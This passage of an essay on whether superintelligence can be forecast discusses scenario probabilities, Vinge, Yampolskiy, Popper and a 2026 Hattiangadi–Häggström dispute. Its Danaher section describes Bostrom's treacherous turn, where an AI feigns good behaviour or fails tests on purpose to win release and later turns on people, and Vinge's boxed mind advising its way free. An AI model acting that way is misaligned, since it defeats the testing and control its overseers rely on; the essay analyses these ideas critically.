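Carlsmith shares some of the agnostic's distrust of detailed scenarios. His own general picture feels to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he expects such visions to usually be wrong. But he rejects what he calls "brute agnosticism", partly because people who care about the future and try to influence it are betting on it whether or not they make forecasts.

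### Many routes to one outcome

Carlsmith notes that his total is a lower bound, because AI systems could seize power in ways that don't fit all six steps. The point applies to any outcome that can come about in more than one way. Suppose twenty mutually exclusive scenarios each have a probability of 2 percent, and all of them end with superintelligence. The probability of superintelligence is then at least 40 percent.

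The general outcome may be probable even if every specific scenario is improbable, as with the 48 scenarios built on Vinge's routes. This is the main limit on the agnostic's second premise. But the general outcome may also be improbable. For example, twenty scenarios at a tenth of a percent each add up to only 2 percent. Estimating the probability of the general outcome requires adding up the routes or finding evidence that bears on all of them at once.

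AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that wrote "AI 2027", has run a four-hour role-playing exercise about the development of advanced AI more than 30 times, according to its *About Us* page. No two runs have been the same. In some, China invades Taiwan, and a few end in a third world war, but most finish with superintelligence. The runs illustrate how different histories can share an ending. They aren't much evidence about how likely that ending is, because the people who designed the exercise expect superintelligence and every run begins with an AI that already programs better than people do.

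Adding up the probabilities of separate routes can also give too high a total. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, a post by the pseudonymous writer TFD, points out that small overestimates accumulate. If each of the twenty scenarios really has a probability of 1 percent and someone rounds it up to 2, the total doubles from 20 to 40 percent. TFD adds that people rarely do the sum and just call the case for something "disjunctive", meaning that it has many routes. Overlapping scenarios also inflate the total, because the sum counts the same futures twice.

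Superintelligence could also fail to arrive for many reasons. A war could destroy chip factories, governments could ban large training runs, investors could lose patience, or the returns to research could collapse. Tversky and Kahneman warned that when people judge probabilities by imagining scenarios, they tend to think an outcome produced by a series of likely steps, such as a plan's success, is more likely than an equally probable outcome that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as the plan's failure. By that reasoning, someone who has read one good story about superintelligence will tend to underrate the chance that it never arrives.

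### What the authors of "AI 2027" can claim

"AI 2027" presents a detailed scenario, even though such scenarios are unlikely to come true, to give people something definite to disagree with and build on. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote it, explains this in AXRP's *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an episode of an AI safety podcast. He and his co-writers tried to make the scenario as plausible as its level of detail allowed. For the most important points, such as whether AI systems would turn against their makers' intentions, they chose what they thought most likely, and then they filled in details that they knew to be unlikely. For example, Lifland recalls giving a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 percent to the particular goals that the AI systems end up with.

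So the authors already accept that their story as a whole is improbable. They can still claim that it is a modal scenario, or close to one. A modal scenario is at least as likely as any other story told in the same detail. The claim is modest, because the most likely of a thousand stories may still have a probability of only 1 percent.

Which scenario counts as the most likely also depends on how finely you divide the possibilities. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that the first superintelligence has the goals its makers intended, and a 70 percent chance that it has one of ten other sets of goals, each equally likely. If you compare all eleven possibilities at once, the intended goals are the most likely, at 30 percent against 7 percent for each of the others. If you first ask whether the goals will be the intended ones, the more likely answer is no, so choosing the most likely option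 at each step leads you to one of the other ten sets, which has only a 7 percent chance.

Choosing the most likely event each month also leaves out surprises, as Lifland explains on AXRP. If some extraordinary event has a 3 percent chance of happening in any given month, a story written this way would never include it. But over three years, the chance of at least one such event is about 67 percent if the months are independent. The history with no such events is still the most likely single history, at 33 percent, because each history with exactly one event in a particular month has a probability of only about 1 percent. Together, though, the 36 histories with exactly one event have a probability of 37 percent. The authors included some surprises to allow for this, and Lifland thinks they should probably have included more, even though critics would have called each one far-fetched.

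Dates cause a similar confusion. The modal year is the single most likely year for an event, while the median date is the point by which the event has a 50 percent chance of having happened. Suppose a forecaster gives superintelligence a 20 percent chance of arriving in 2027, 15 percent in 2028, 10 percent in 2029 and 8 percent in 2030, and spreads the remaining 47 percent thinly over later years and the possibility that it never comes. The modal year is 2027, but the median falls in 2030, when the total first passes 50 percent. Forecasts of new technology often have this shape, since a project can run decades late but can't finish before today.

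"AI 2027" follows the modal year, the one its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, thought most likely. His median forecast for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do roughly everything human experts can, was 2027 when the work began. By publication in April 2025 it was 2028, and Lifland's was 2031. Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text, explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the team kept the original year because it was still Kokotajlo's modal prediction and "because it would be annoying to change".

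AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) says that the Guardian, the Independent and others later missed this distinction. They compared the old modal year with new median dates, which exaggerated how far the forecasts had moved. Kokotajlo's median had moved about two and a half years later, to December 2030. The group's forecasts have since moved earlier. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of programming went from late 2029 to mid-2028.

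## Whether minds smarter than ours are beyond foresight

The agnostic's third premise combines two claims. The first is that nobody can foresee future inventions. This argument is best known from the philosopher Karl Popper, and it would apply even if machines never became very intelligent. The second is that nobody can foresee what minds greater than ours will do. This claim comes mainly from Vinge, and if it is right, the Singularity differs in kind from other changes that are hard to forecast.

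### The opaque wall

Vinge first encountered the problem as a writer. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* quotes his recollection that he never wrote the sequel he thought important, about the first human with amplified intelligence. When he tried something similar, the editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

According to Vinge's 1993 essay, other science fiction writers ran into the same difficulty, an "opaque wall across the future", when they tried to work out in detail what technology would do. They could once set their most extravagant ideas millions of years ahead. Now careful extrapolation led to something unknowable quite soon, and even an empire of a few planets seemed to belong to a post-human age.

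But a novelist needs scenes, motives and conversations, and a forecaster may need much less. Whether humans survive, for instance, is a yes-or-no question.

Vinge also considered only some superhuman minds to be beyond foresight. He called a human-level mind that runs very fast "weakly superhuman", and he predicted what one would do if it were locked up by masters who thought a million times more slowly. Within some years of its own time, it would come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set it free. A strongly superhuman mind would differ from ours in quality, as a human mind differs from a dog's, even a dog's mind running very fast.

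In his best-known comparison, Vinge says we would understand a superintelligence about as well as a goldfish understands us. The comparison isn't in the 1993 essay, but Hanson was already attributing it to him in 1998, and Vinge used it in a 2008 interview published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024): "A goldfish could not understand what we are doing here this afternoon".

Yudkowsky (2007) separates a core claim from a strong claim in Vinge's position. The core claim is that technology will soon improve on human intelligence and make the future much weirder than most science fiction. The strong claim is that this future is "absolutely unpredictable", because you would have to be at least as smart as a superhuman intelligence to know what it would do. Many people could accept the core claim and still make forecasts. The agnostic needs something close to the strong one, which rests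 on an argument in three steps:

1. After a Singularity, minds smarter than ours will govern events.
2. We cannot understand minds smarter than ours.
3. So we cannot predict events.

The first step may be false if, as Nielsen suggested, superintelligent machines have no interest in running human affairs. The second could mean that we can't understand such minds fully, which is easy to believe, or that we can't understand them at all. The conclusion follows only if predicting what a mind does requires understanding it. In the email discussion after Hanson's symposium, one participant pointed out that insects don't need to understand humans to predict them. A butterfly that flees from anything large responds correctly to most of the humans it meets, and lice have lived off people very successfully.

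Vinge himself told Orban that his claim might be moot if people become smarter along with the machines. The roboticist Hans Moravec had told Vinge in 1982 that the change would look smooth to anyone taking part, and that he intended "to ride that curve". This view may comfort people who live through a slow transition, but it doesn't help anyone who has to forecast the change beforehand.

### Yampolskiy's proof

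The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy turned the strong claim into a short proof. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, sets out to show that people can't precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system, even if they know its final goals. The proof works by contradiction:

- Suppose that a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
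- That person could then make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as the superintelligence.
- But a superintelligence is, by definition, smarter than any person.
- So nobody can accurately predict its decisions.

The proof rules out only perfect prediction. The survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) lists a later version of the paper with a more exact subtitle, "On the Impossibility of Accurately Predicting All Actions of a Smarter Agent". Predicting 99 of every 100 decisions would not contradict the proof, because the superintelligence's whole advantage might lie in the hundredth. A decent chess player can guess many of a champion's moves and still lose every game because of the few they don't foresee.

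The second line of the proof also assumes that people make their predictions unaided. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* states this condition as "without machine aid". The programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, could have found out its next move by running a second copy, without getting any better at chess themselves. People might predict a superintelligence's actions in the same way, but they would have to trust the copy.

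Yampolskiy adds two older results from computer science. Rice's theorem rules out any general method for deciding whether a program will behave in a particular way, such as producing a certain output. Stephen Wolfram's principle of computational irreducibility is that the only way to find out what some programs will do is to run them. Both apply to quite simple programs, so neither is specific to minds smarter than ours. They also allow rougher forecasts. Yampolskiy cites work by Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld, who were able to predict the large-scale behaviour of some irreducible systems while ignoring small details.

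He grants that statistical predictions can still do better than chance, and that people may be able to predict the overall outcome of a system's actions without knowing the steps. He also predicts that all sufficiently intelligent agents will converge on the same instrumental goals, meaning goals that are useful for achieving almost any end.

His proof therefore does little to support the idea of an opaque wall, but it does count against scenarios that describe step by step how a superintelligence gets what it wants. A writer can't work out every step of such a scenario through intelligence alone, and would need luck or help.

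### A fog instead of a wall

In his own comment in the 1998 symposium, Hanson rejected the second step, that we can't understand minds smarter than ours. The goldfish comparison assumes that minds can be ranked on a single scale and that no creature can understand another ranked much higher. Hanson thought goldfish fail to understand us because they seem incapable of any abstract understanding. Humans have general language, which can express a huge range of ideas, and theories of logic and computation distinguish sharply between general systems like this and much more restricted ones. How well a general mind understands another depends mostly on how much it knows about minds.

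Hanson pointed out how much researchers had learned about quantum computers after only a few years of serious thought. He added that groups of people already understand things that no single member does, so the limits of one brain aren't the limits of humanity. The best account of the new minds might need concepts that nobody has developed yet, but he saw little reason to think that people couldn't develop them or learn them from someone else. He thought our view of the future fades "into a fog of possibilities, as usual", rather than stopping at a wall as Vinge had claimed.

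Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against this. His intuition still favoured the strong claim, but he had also come to find a more level-headed picture plausible. In that picture, the self-aware part of a superhuman might be no deeper than a human mind, while an enormous amount of unconscious processing gave it something like extraordinarily good intuition. Hanson was mostly satisfied that Vinge didn't mean "unknowable" literally, but he noticed that Vinge still liked to use the word.

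Hanson's argument is a good reply to the goldfish comparison, but understanding something once somebody explains it is different from foreseeing it. Mathematicians have taken centuries to find proofs that a student can follow in an afternoon. Damien Sullivan, another commentator, compared the gap between us and superhuman minds to that between a computer with 4 kilobytes of memory and one with 16 megabytes. He thought a broad-minded human could follow anything such a mind did, given enough time and data. But a forecaster has limited time and doesn't have the data until the events have happened.

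Bostrom, who had listed unpredictability as one of the three parts of the Singularity, still tried to predict some of what would follow it. He expected a superintelligence to spread through space in a growing sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several independent superintelligences competed with one another, it should be possible to predict some of their behaviour using economics. He also expected the values of a superintelligence's makers to shape the world, so anyone who knew those values would know roughly where the world was going. He thought only a fairly small number of values were plausible, namely those influential people would hold when the first superintelligence appeared. The future would then have a few "tracks", each leading to its own end state.

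Each of these predictions depends on assumptions. Economics applies only if there are several agents with conflicting goals and limited resources, and Yudkowsky questioned all of that in another 1998 comment. Bostrom himself suspected that there might not be several competing agents. The track hypothesis requires the makers of the superintelligence to give it the values they intend, and Bostrom allowed that they might make a serious mistake. Even someone who knew its values might not be able to work out the result. For example, they might know that a superintelligence wanted as much pleasure in the universe as possible but not know what it would build.

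Bostrom also objected that strict unpredictability would remove any reason to try to make the Singularity go well, because nobody could anticipate the consequences of their actions. This doesn't make the claim false, but people who accept it can't consistently recommend ways to steer events. Vinge does recommend steering in his essay, because he thinks humans set the initial conditions. He compares this to starting an avalanche, and concedes that "it may not be clear what the right guiding nudge really is".

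Nielsen, whom Vinge answered by name and Yampolskiy later quoted at length, began by defining prediction. Hardly any forecast is certain, and Nielsen calls an event predictable if we don't give every possible outcome the same probability. Before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody could be sure that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the evidence made it very likely. By this standard, calling the future completely unpredictable means claiming that we have no reason to think any possibility more likely than another, which is a much stronger claim than saying that we can't be sure what will happen.

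Nielsen then gave examples of futures that we can already exclude or nearly exclude. Special relativity implies that anyone who could send signals faster than light could also send them back in time, so a superintelligence very probably can't do either. In 1982 two groups proved that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. They used only facts that physicists had known since the 1920s, so people can discover new limits on future technology without discovering new physics. Computer scientists have also proved mathematically that some problems, including one called Succinct Circuit Value, take an ordinary computer impractically long to solve, however good its program is.

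Vinge had once suggested that superhumans might be able to achieve any goal that humans could state and objectively check, but he conceded that Nielsen had found clear goals that nobody could achieve.

More recent work by AI Impacts, a research group, applies the same approach to prediction itself. According to the group, the uncertainty in a pinball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a disk. After 12 bounces, an error the width of an atom has grown by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, to roughly the size of the disks. Nobody can measure the ball's position more finely than the width of an atom, so not even a superintelligence could predict a thirteenth bounce. But it could still decide where the ball ends up by catching it, so a mind can sometimes control an outcome it couldn't have predicted.

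Exclusions like these also have to specify the means exactly. Yampolskiy quotes the example that even an arbitrarily smart agent shouldn't be able to turn lead into gold with ordinary chemicals. That is true, but physicists have made gold from lead in particle accelerators, so a medieval sceptic who said that nobody would ever do so would have been wrong. Nielsen also admitted that physical limits are arguably not the most interesting ones, and wasn't sure that anyone could say much about how social, political and economic institutions would develop.

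### Knowing the winner but not the moves

In his 2008 essay *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky uses chess to show how someone can predict a better mind's success without predicting its actions. He imagines Kasparov playing an ordinary grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell their styles apart, so he would guess the same next move for either of them. His belief that Kasparov is the better player therefore doesn't change the moves he predicts, but it does lead him to expect that Kasparov will win.

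Arbital calls this state of mind "Vingean uncertainty": we become less confident about what an intelligent agent will do and more confident about the result. Suppose Deep Blue makes 40 moves in a game, and you have a 1 in 20 chance of guessing each one. Your chance of guessing them all is about 1 in 10⁵², but you can still be nearly certain that Deep Blue will beat you.

Arbital sharpens the point with an imaginary chess player called RandomBlue, which picks each move at random using the probabilities you would assign to Deep Blue's legal moves. If there are 20 legal moves and you have no idea which one Deep Blue will choose, you can give each 5 percent. Your forecast of the next move is always the same for both players, but you expect Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to play badly.

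A surprising move also means something different from each player. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, it has probably found something you missed, so your position is worse than you believed. If RandomBlue makes the same move, the lottery has probably picked a bad one, and you can expect to win sooner. So if you know that an agent is intelligent, you can infer something about where its actions lead that you can't infer from your forecasts of the individual actions.

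This undermines the inference that if we can't understand a mind, we can't predict events. It also partly supports the agnostic, because it suggests that forecasts of a superintelligence's methods will be much worse than forecasts of its success. A scenario that specifies which inventions and tricks an AI uses to gain power, and in what order, goes well beyond what anyone can know under Vingean uncertainty.

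However, chess is a favourable case because the rules are fixed, there are only three possible results, and everyone knows that Deep Blue is trying to win. A reader commenting on *Belief in Intelligence* points out that you can't predict the result of Kasparov's game from probabilities for each of his choices unless you also know that he wants to win.

### When nobody knows the goal

Suppose you watch a brilliant player face a beginner, but you aren't sure what the brilliant player wants. You think there is a 60 percent chance that they want to win and a 40 percent chance that they want to lose, perhaps to encourage the beginner. Whatever they want, they get it 99 percent of the time. The probability that they win is

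0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.598

or about 60 percent. You are almost certain that the player will succeed, but your forecast of the result is only as good as your guess about the goal. With a superintelligence, the list of possible goals may be very long. Even the authors of "AI 2027" thought the particular goals in their own story unlikely.

Arbital suggests two ways to do better. One is to reason about means. If we found a well-designed alien machine, we could guess, without knowing its purpose, that its pipes were metal because metal keeps its shape, and that its cables were superconducting to carry power efficiently. Similarly, we might expect a superintelligence to collect energy and materials because they would help with nearly any final goal. Chess players likewise avoid being checkmated early, whether they want to win, draw or prolong the game.

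This kind of reasoning covers most goals, but not, for example, a player's goal of losing. It is also better for predicting what a superintelligence would do to reach its goal than what the world would be like afterwards. Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that the way an AI pursues its goal could be enough to decide whether humans survive, because an AI that collects resources without limit may take those that people need to live. But this holds only if the AI has no goal that gives it a reason to leave people enough.

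The other way is to infer the goal from the agent's record. If an agent's past actions keep producing results that fit a short description, such as "Deep Blue wins", we can guess that this is its goal and expect its future actions to produce similar results. This works well for chess programs, which have no reason to hide that they are trying to win.

### What watching such a mind can tell us

In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, the philosopher John Danaher (2015) examines what happens to this method when an AI does have a reason to hide its goals. He starts from an old argument against the existence of God. Some suffering seems pointless, such as that of a deer that dies in a forest fire with nobody there to see it. If it seems pointless, it probably is, and a good and all-powerful God wouldn't allow pointless suffering. Sceptical theists accept that the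 suffering seems pointless, but deny that we can conclude anything from this, because God may have reasons we can't understand.

Danaher finds the same kind of argument in *Superintelligence*. Critics of Bostrom's warnings propose testing an AI in a closed environment and releasing it only after it has behaved well many times. Bostrom replies that an unfriendly AI might behave well in order to be released, then turn on people once it is too strong to stop. He calls this the "treacherous turn". The AI might also fail tests on purpose to hide how capable it is, or disguise its thinking if it suspected its programmers were watching. In both debates, one side appeals to a mind much greater than ours to argue that we can't infer how things are from how they seem.

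If suffering may always serve a purpose that we can't see, as sceptical theists hold, then a believer who finds an injured child in a forest can't be sure that helping is right. Danaher thinks the treacherous turn may create a similar problem, though only for our dealings with AI. If an AI can hide its intelligence until it is ready to act, then perhaps one is already doing so. He gives the deliberately silly examples of Google's self-driving car and IBM's quiz-playing program Watson.

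Danaher then develops two opposing arguments, without choosing between them. The first is that these consequences are absurd, so Bostrom should drop or revise the idea. Engineers have always learned about machines by testing them, and refusing to trust any number of good results is like doubting that the sun will rise tomorrow. The second is that we don't know what such a mind could do, so we should be even more worried than Bostrom is and stop AI research altogether.

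The comparison with the sun is weak because an AI, unlike the sun, could gain by misleading us. But tests can still be informative even if an AI might be deceptive. Suppose an honest system never misbehaves in a test, while a deceptive one does so detectably in 10 percent of tests. After 50 clean and independent tests, the odds that the system is deceptive fall to about a two-hundredth of what they were, because 0.9⁵⁰ is roughly 0.005. If the deceptive system never detectably misbehaves in a test, we learn nothing from clean tests, however many we run. Real tests are also less independent than this, since a system that recognizes one as a test will probably recognize others like it. How much people can learn by watching an AI therefore depends on how well it can deceive them, and probably shrinks as it becomes more capable.

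The treacherous turn also weakens Bostrom's own reply to Vinge. In 1998 he hoped to predict the future from a superintelligence's values. If its behaviour doesn't reveal those values, forecasters have to infer them some other way, such as from its makers' intentions or its internal workings.

Even so, Bostrom predicts that a mind greater than ours, if its goals conflict with ours, will behave well while it is weak. Someone who holds that such minds are completely inscrutable can't predict even that. They also can't treat an AI's good behaviour as reassuring or its bad behaviour as a warning, because either would require some idea of how its behaviour now relates to what it will do later.

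## Whether inventions and choices not yet made can be foreseen

Every Singularity scenario depends on inventions that nobody has made yet. Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict a future that depends on such inventions.

### Popper's argument

Popper was writing against historicism, his name for theories that claim to find laws in history and to predict its course from them. His main example was Marx, who expected capitalism to break down into socialism as feudalism had broken down into capitalism. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Popper claimed to have refuted all such theories on strictly logical grounds. A blog post, Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?*, gives the five steps of his argument, which are roughly these:

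1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So no scientific theory of history can serve as a basis for predicting it.
5. So historicists are attempting something impossible.

*Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"* (McDonough, 2021) illustrates the first three steps with Thomas Malthus, who predicted that population growth would soon lead to mass starvation. Malthus used the best knowledge of the day, but couldn't know what farmers would later learn about growing more food.

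The argument depends mostly on step 2. Popper thought it convincing in itself, because "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". He admitted that this wasn't a proof, but said he had worked one out elsewhere, meant to show that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results. Roughly, a scientist who could work out today what they will conclude from next year's research would already have reached that conclusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he inferred that no society can scientifically predict its own future knowledge. An observer outside the society might be able to, but forecasters live in the society whose discoveries they want to predict.

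Popper immediately limited his conclusion to predictions of history, and only so far as events are "influenced by the growth of our knowledge". Economists, for example, can still predict that certain things will happen under certain conditions. Elsewhere he distinguished conditional predictions ("if X happens, Y will happen") from unconditional prophecies ("Y will happen"). Astronomers can prophesy eclipses because the solar system is isolated and repeats itself. Societies are neither isolated nor repetitive, so he saw no reason to infer from our ability to predict eclipses that we can predict revolutions.

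This limit is a problem both for people who expect a particular Singularity scenario and for people who deny that there will be a Singularity. An intelligence explosion largely consists of growing knowledge, and predicting that AI research will stall means predicting that researchers won't find a way past the next obstacle. Popper did allow conditional forecasts, which would include "If AI systems can do a researcher's work for a tenth of the cost, AI companies will use them."

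Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* identifies a more basic weakness in step 2. Popper counts something as future knowledge only if nobody has it yet, so by definition nobody has it now. But it doesn't follow that nobody can predict what people will later accept as knowledge. Suppose a professor tells a class that they'll get some exam questions wrong, because nobody can know the answer to a question they don't know the answer to. That reason is true, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions. Similarly, Popper's definition can't show how much of tomorrow's knowledge is out of our reach. The article accepts that unforeseen discoveries will probably shape history, as they have before, but this is a reasonable guess from experience, whereas Popper had promised to show it by logic.

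The article also points out that someone could predict one important development without being able to predict them all. Step 3 is therefore ambiguous. It could mean that nobody can predict the whole course of history, which few people would dispute, or that nobody can predict any part of history that depends on new knowledge, which the argument doesn't establish.

### The wheel

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre took up Popper's argument in *After Virtue*, using an example he credits to Popper. Two people in the Old Stone Age are discussing the future when one predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The first describes a rim, spokes and a hub, and then realises that nobody is going to invent the wheel because they have just invented it themselves. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, who writes about rare events, tells a similar story in *The Black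 Swan* (2007) about a Stone Age forecaster reporting to the tribe's chief planner, who will miss most of what matters if the report leaves out the wheel, but who must already be well on the way to building a wheel to be able to describe one.

MacIntyre applies the argument only to inventions that need a radically new concept. Jules Verne's flying machines don't count, because anyone who knows what a bird is and what a machine is can combine the two ideas. By this test, superintelligence is much more like a flying machine than like the wheel. Everyone knows what a machine is and what it means to be more intelligent than somebody, and Good combined the two ideas in 1965. So MacIntyre's argument doesn't rule out predicting that superintelligence will come. It may well rule out predicting how superintelligence will work, and it almost certainly rules out describing what superintelligence would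 go on to invent.

MacIntyre also meant rationally grounded prediction, which excludes lucky guesses. He mentions Mother Shipton, a legendary English prophetess who supposedly foretold aeroplanes in the sixteenth century. Even if she did, she had no good reason to expect them.

MacIntyre tried to support the conclusion with a theorem from logic. He considered a program that uses the state of mathematics and the talents of living mathematicians to name some unproved statements that somebody will prove within ten years. He argued that the program would need a mechanical procedure for telling provable statements from unprovable ones, which Alonzo Church had shown in the 1930s does not exist for arithmetic. But Church's result only rules out a procedure that gives the right answer for every statement. The program needs to identify only some provable statements, and a forecaster would be happy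 to be right nine times out of ten. A mathematician who sees three promising partial results in two years has some reason to expect a full proof before having one.

The physicist David Deutsch holds a stricter view. He separates prediction, which draws conclusions from good explanations, from prophecy, which claims to know what nobody can know yet. According to a passage quoted in the blog noah's notes, no good explanation can predict an outcome "significantly affected by the creation of new knowledge", or even its probability. The blog adds that people in 1900 had no idea of the internet, so they didn't think it unlikely.

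*The Principle of Optimism* applies this to the fear that curing ageing would overcrowd the planet. It is easy to calculate what each extra person would need to live at today's standard, but nobody can calculate what that person might discover that would help to provide it. A forecaster who counts only the needs will be too gloomy, as Malthus was. Forecasters might make the same mistake if they project the dangers of AI but leave out safety methods not yet invented, although new knowledge could also make AI more dangerous.

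Moore's law is a difficult case for Deutsch. In 1971 nobody knew which inventions would keep it going, yet it held for more than four decades. The number of transistors on a chip was predictable even though the discoveries behind it weren't, much as an insurer can predict the number of house fires next year without knowing which houses will burn. MacIntyre accepts something similar. *After Virtue, 3rd edition*, Dallas Baptist University's outline of his book, lists statistical regularities among the predictable parts of human life, along with people's schedules and the ordinary regularities of nature.

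Popper and Deutsch could reply that Moore's law was a trend, not a scientific law. Popper warned that a trend can change or reverse when the conditions behind it change, as population growth did after 1970. But forecasters can study those conditions, such as how much money and how many engineers a trend requires. Extrapolation has also worked well for some measures of AI progress. New knowledge therefore makes such forecasts less reliable but not worthless.

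### Hattiangadi and Häggström

In 2026 two researchers at the Institute for Future Studies in Stockholm disagreed about whether arguments like these make it unreasonable to worry about superintelligence. In a video clip, the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi called the claim that AI will probably become smarter than people by 2030 baseless. Olle Häggström (2026), in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, transcribes her argument, which goes like this:

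- Scenarios in which AI destroys humanity assume that AI becomes smarter than we are.
- People expect this because they think machines will soon be able to build machines smarter than themselves.
- But nobody can say exactly what operations a machine would have to carry out to build one smarter than us. If anyone could, they "would have done that already".
- So the expectation is pure speculation, and there is no rational basis for concern.

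Häggström notes that the conclusion could mean either that the probability of such AI by 2030 is insignificant, or that we should ignore the possibility however probable it is. He thinks the argument fails on both readings, because its only premise about AI is that the technology doesn't exist yet. If the argument worked, it would apply to every future technology. Economists, for example, would have no basis for forecasting growth, since most of the growth they forecast comes from new and improved technology. Häggström likes Taleb's story about the wheel and has often quoted it, but he reads it as a call for humility in making predictions. He says Hattiangadi turns the same idea into a reason to dismiss any concern about a technology whose details we don't know.

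His main example is nuclear energy. On 11 September 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford said in a talk that anyone looking for a source of power in the transformation of atoms "was talking moonshine". The next day, the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. If a neutron hits a nucleus and releases two more neutrons, those can hit two more nuclei, and so on. After 80 doublings there are 2⁸⁰ neutrons, or about a million billion billion, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium.

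Rutherford had a good reason for his remark, because physicists at the time fired particles at atoms and used far more energy than they got back. He was right about that method but wrong to conclude that no other method would do better. Hattiangadi's inference has the same gap, since showing that no known method leads to a certain result does not show that nobody will find a method that does.

Szilard didn't know which element would sustain a chain reaction or exactly how to build a nuclear bomb, and fission, the splitting of uranium nuclei, wasn't discovered until the end of 1938. But he was worried enough to patent the idea of a chain reaction and have the British Admiralty keep the patent secret. In August 1939 he and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt in a letter that such bombs might be possible. There was still no bomb and no working chain reaction, so by Hattiangadi's standard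 the letter had no rational basis, which Häggström calls "a crazy position to take".

He chose this example knowing how it turned out. Other warnings about future technology have not come true so far, such as the one from the 1980s about tiny self-copying machines that would consume the living world. The example is therefore weak evidence about how likely superintelligence is. But Hattiangadi's argument is meant to hold whenever nobody knows how to build the thing in question, so one good counterexample is enough to refute it.

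Two of her other assumptions are also doubtful. People can know how to build something and still not have built it, because it costs too much or takes too long. For instance, physicists have detailed designs for a particle collider several times the size of the largest one built so far. Engineers also don't always need to know the exact operations in advance, because training can find a program that works without anyone knowing beforehand what it will look like. Nobody could have written out the operations by which today's language models translate a poem, and the developers who trained those models still can't fully describe them.

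Hattiangadi's position is easier to defend if she means only that nobody can justify calling superintelligence likely by 2030. An agnostic could agree, but would also have to say that nobody can justify ruling it out by then, so "we should not be concerned" doesn't follow. Häggström recommends looking instead at technical research on whether AI could speed up its own development. He grants that this research is partly speculative, but it draws on data.

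He also objects to what her view would mean in practice. If we can't reason about technologies before they exist, we have to build them and see what happens. That has mostly served people well, because when an inventor died in a crash, others could learn from it and improve the design. But a badly made superintelligence might leave nobody alive to learn from the failure.

### How, whether, when and what

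Hattiangadi and Häggström disagree about how much depends on our ignorance of how a future technology will work. Popper and Taleb show that nobody can fully know this. Hattiangadi treats their point as if it also settled whether the technology will come. But whether it will come, when it will come, how it will work and what it will do are different questions, and people have often known a good deal about one and very little about another.

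At the beginning of the twentieth century, some people correctly predicted that television would come and roughly what it would do, without understanding how to make a television set. H. G. Wells put "atomic bombs" in a novel in 1914, almost twenty years before Szilard's idea of a nuclear chain reaction. Wells foresaw that they would ruin cities, but imagined that each one would go on exploding for days. The 1939 letter to Roosevelt was also right about the most important effect and wrong about a detail. It warned that a single bomb carried by boat could destroy a whole port. It also said that such bombs might be too heavy for an aircraft, but American aircraft dropped two six years later.

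The date of commercial fusion power has been hard to predict. Physicists knew by the 1950s that joining light nuclei releases enormous amounts of energy. This process powers the Sun, and the United States had set off a fusion bomb in 1952. They also knew that the purpose of a fusion power station would be to generate electricity. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted at a United Nations conference that people would learn to release fusion energy in a controlled way within two decades. Seventy years later, no power station was selling electricity from fusion. In 2022 a laser experiment in California got more energy out of its fuel than the lasers had delivered to it, but far less than the lasers had drawn from the grid.

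Rutherford dismissed nuclear power the day before Szilard found the principle behind it, and Bhabha expected fusion power at least half a century too soon. When nobody knows how to build something, its date is very uncertain in both directions. An agnostic can fairly use this against "AI 2027", or against anyone else who names a year, but it is a much weaker argument against the claim that superintelligence will come eventually. Human brains give that claim some support, because they show that physical things can be as intelligent as people, just as birds showed that things heavier than air can fly. But there is no example in nature of anything more intelligent than people, so brains are better evidence for human-level AI than for superintelligence.

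### Choices that nobody has made yet

*Secular Stories Part 3*, in The North American Anglican, explains that MacIntyre lists four sources of unpredictability. One is invention, and the other three concern decisions and accidents.

If you haven't decided between two jobs, you can't yet predict which you'll take. Friends who know you well may be able to guess, but what they do may affect your choice, and they haven't made all their own decisions either. MacIntyre concludes that each person's uncertainty about their own future adds to everyone else's. The same applies to the head of an AI company who hasn't decided whether to release a model and the officials who haven't decided how to respond.

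People also try to predict one another while hiding their own intentions. An AI company that wants to know how fast a rival is moving has to guess what the rival wants it to believe. MacIntyre adds that in real life the players aren't known in advance. In a board game of the Battle of Gettysburg, a fairly good player can win with the Confederate army, although Robert E. Lee was a much better general and lost, because the player knows from the start which units will fight, where and for how long, and Lee didn't know this. Anyone who designs a role-playing exercise about advanced AI has to decide beforehand which companies and governments take part, so the exercise will miss any actor that nobody thought of.

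Finally, accidents can change politics in ways no forecaster could have predicted. William III of England, for example, died after his horse stumbled on a molehill.

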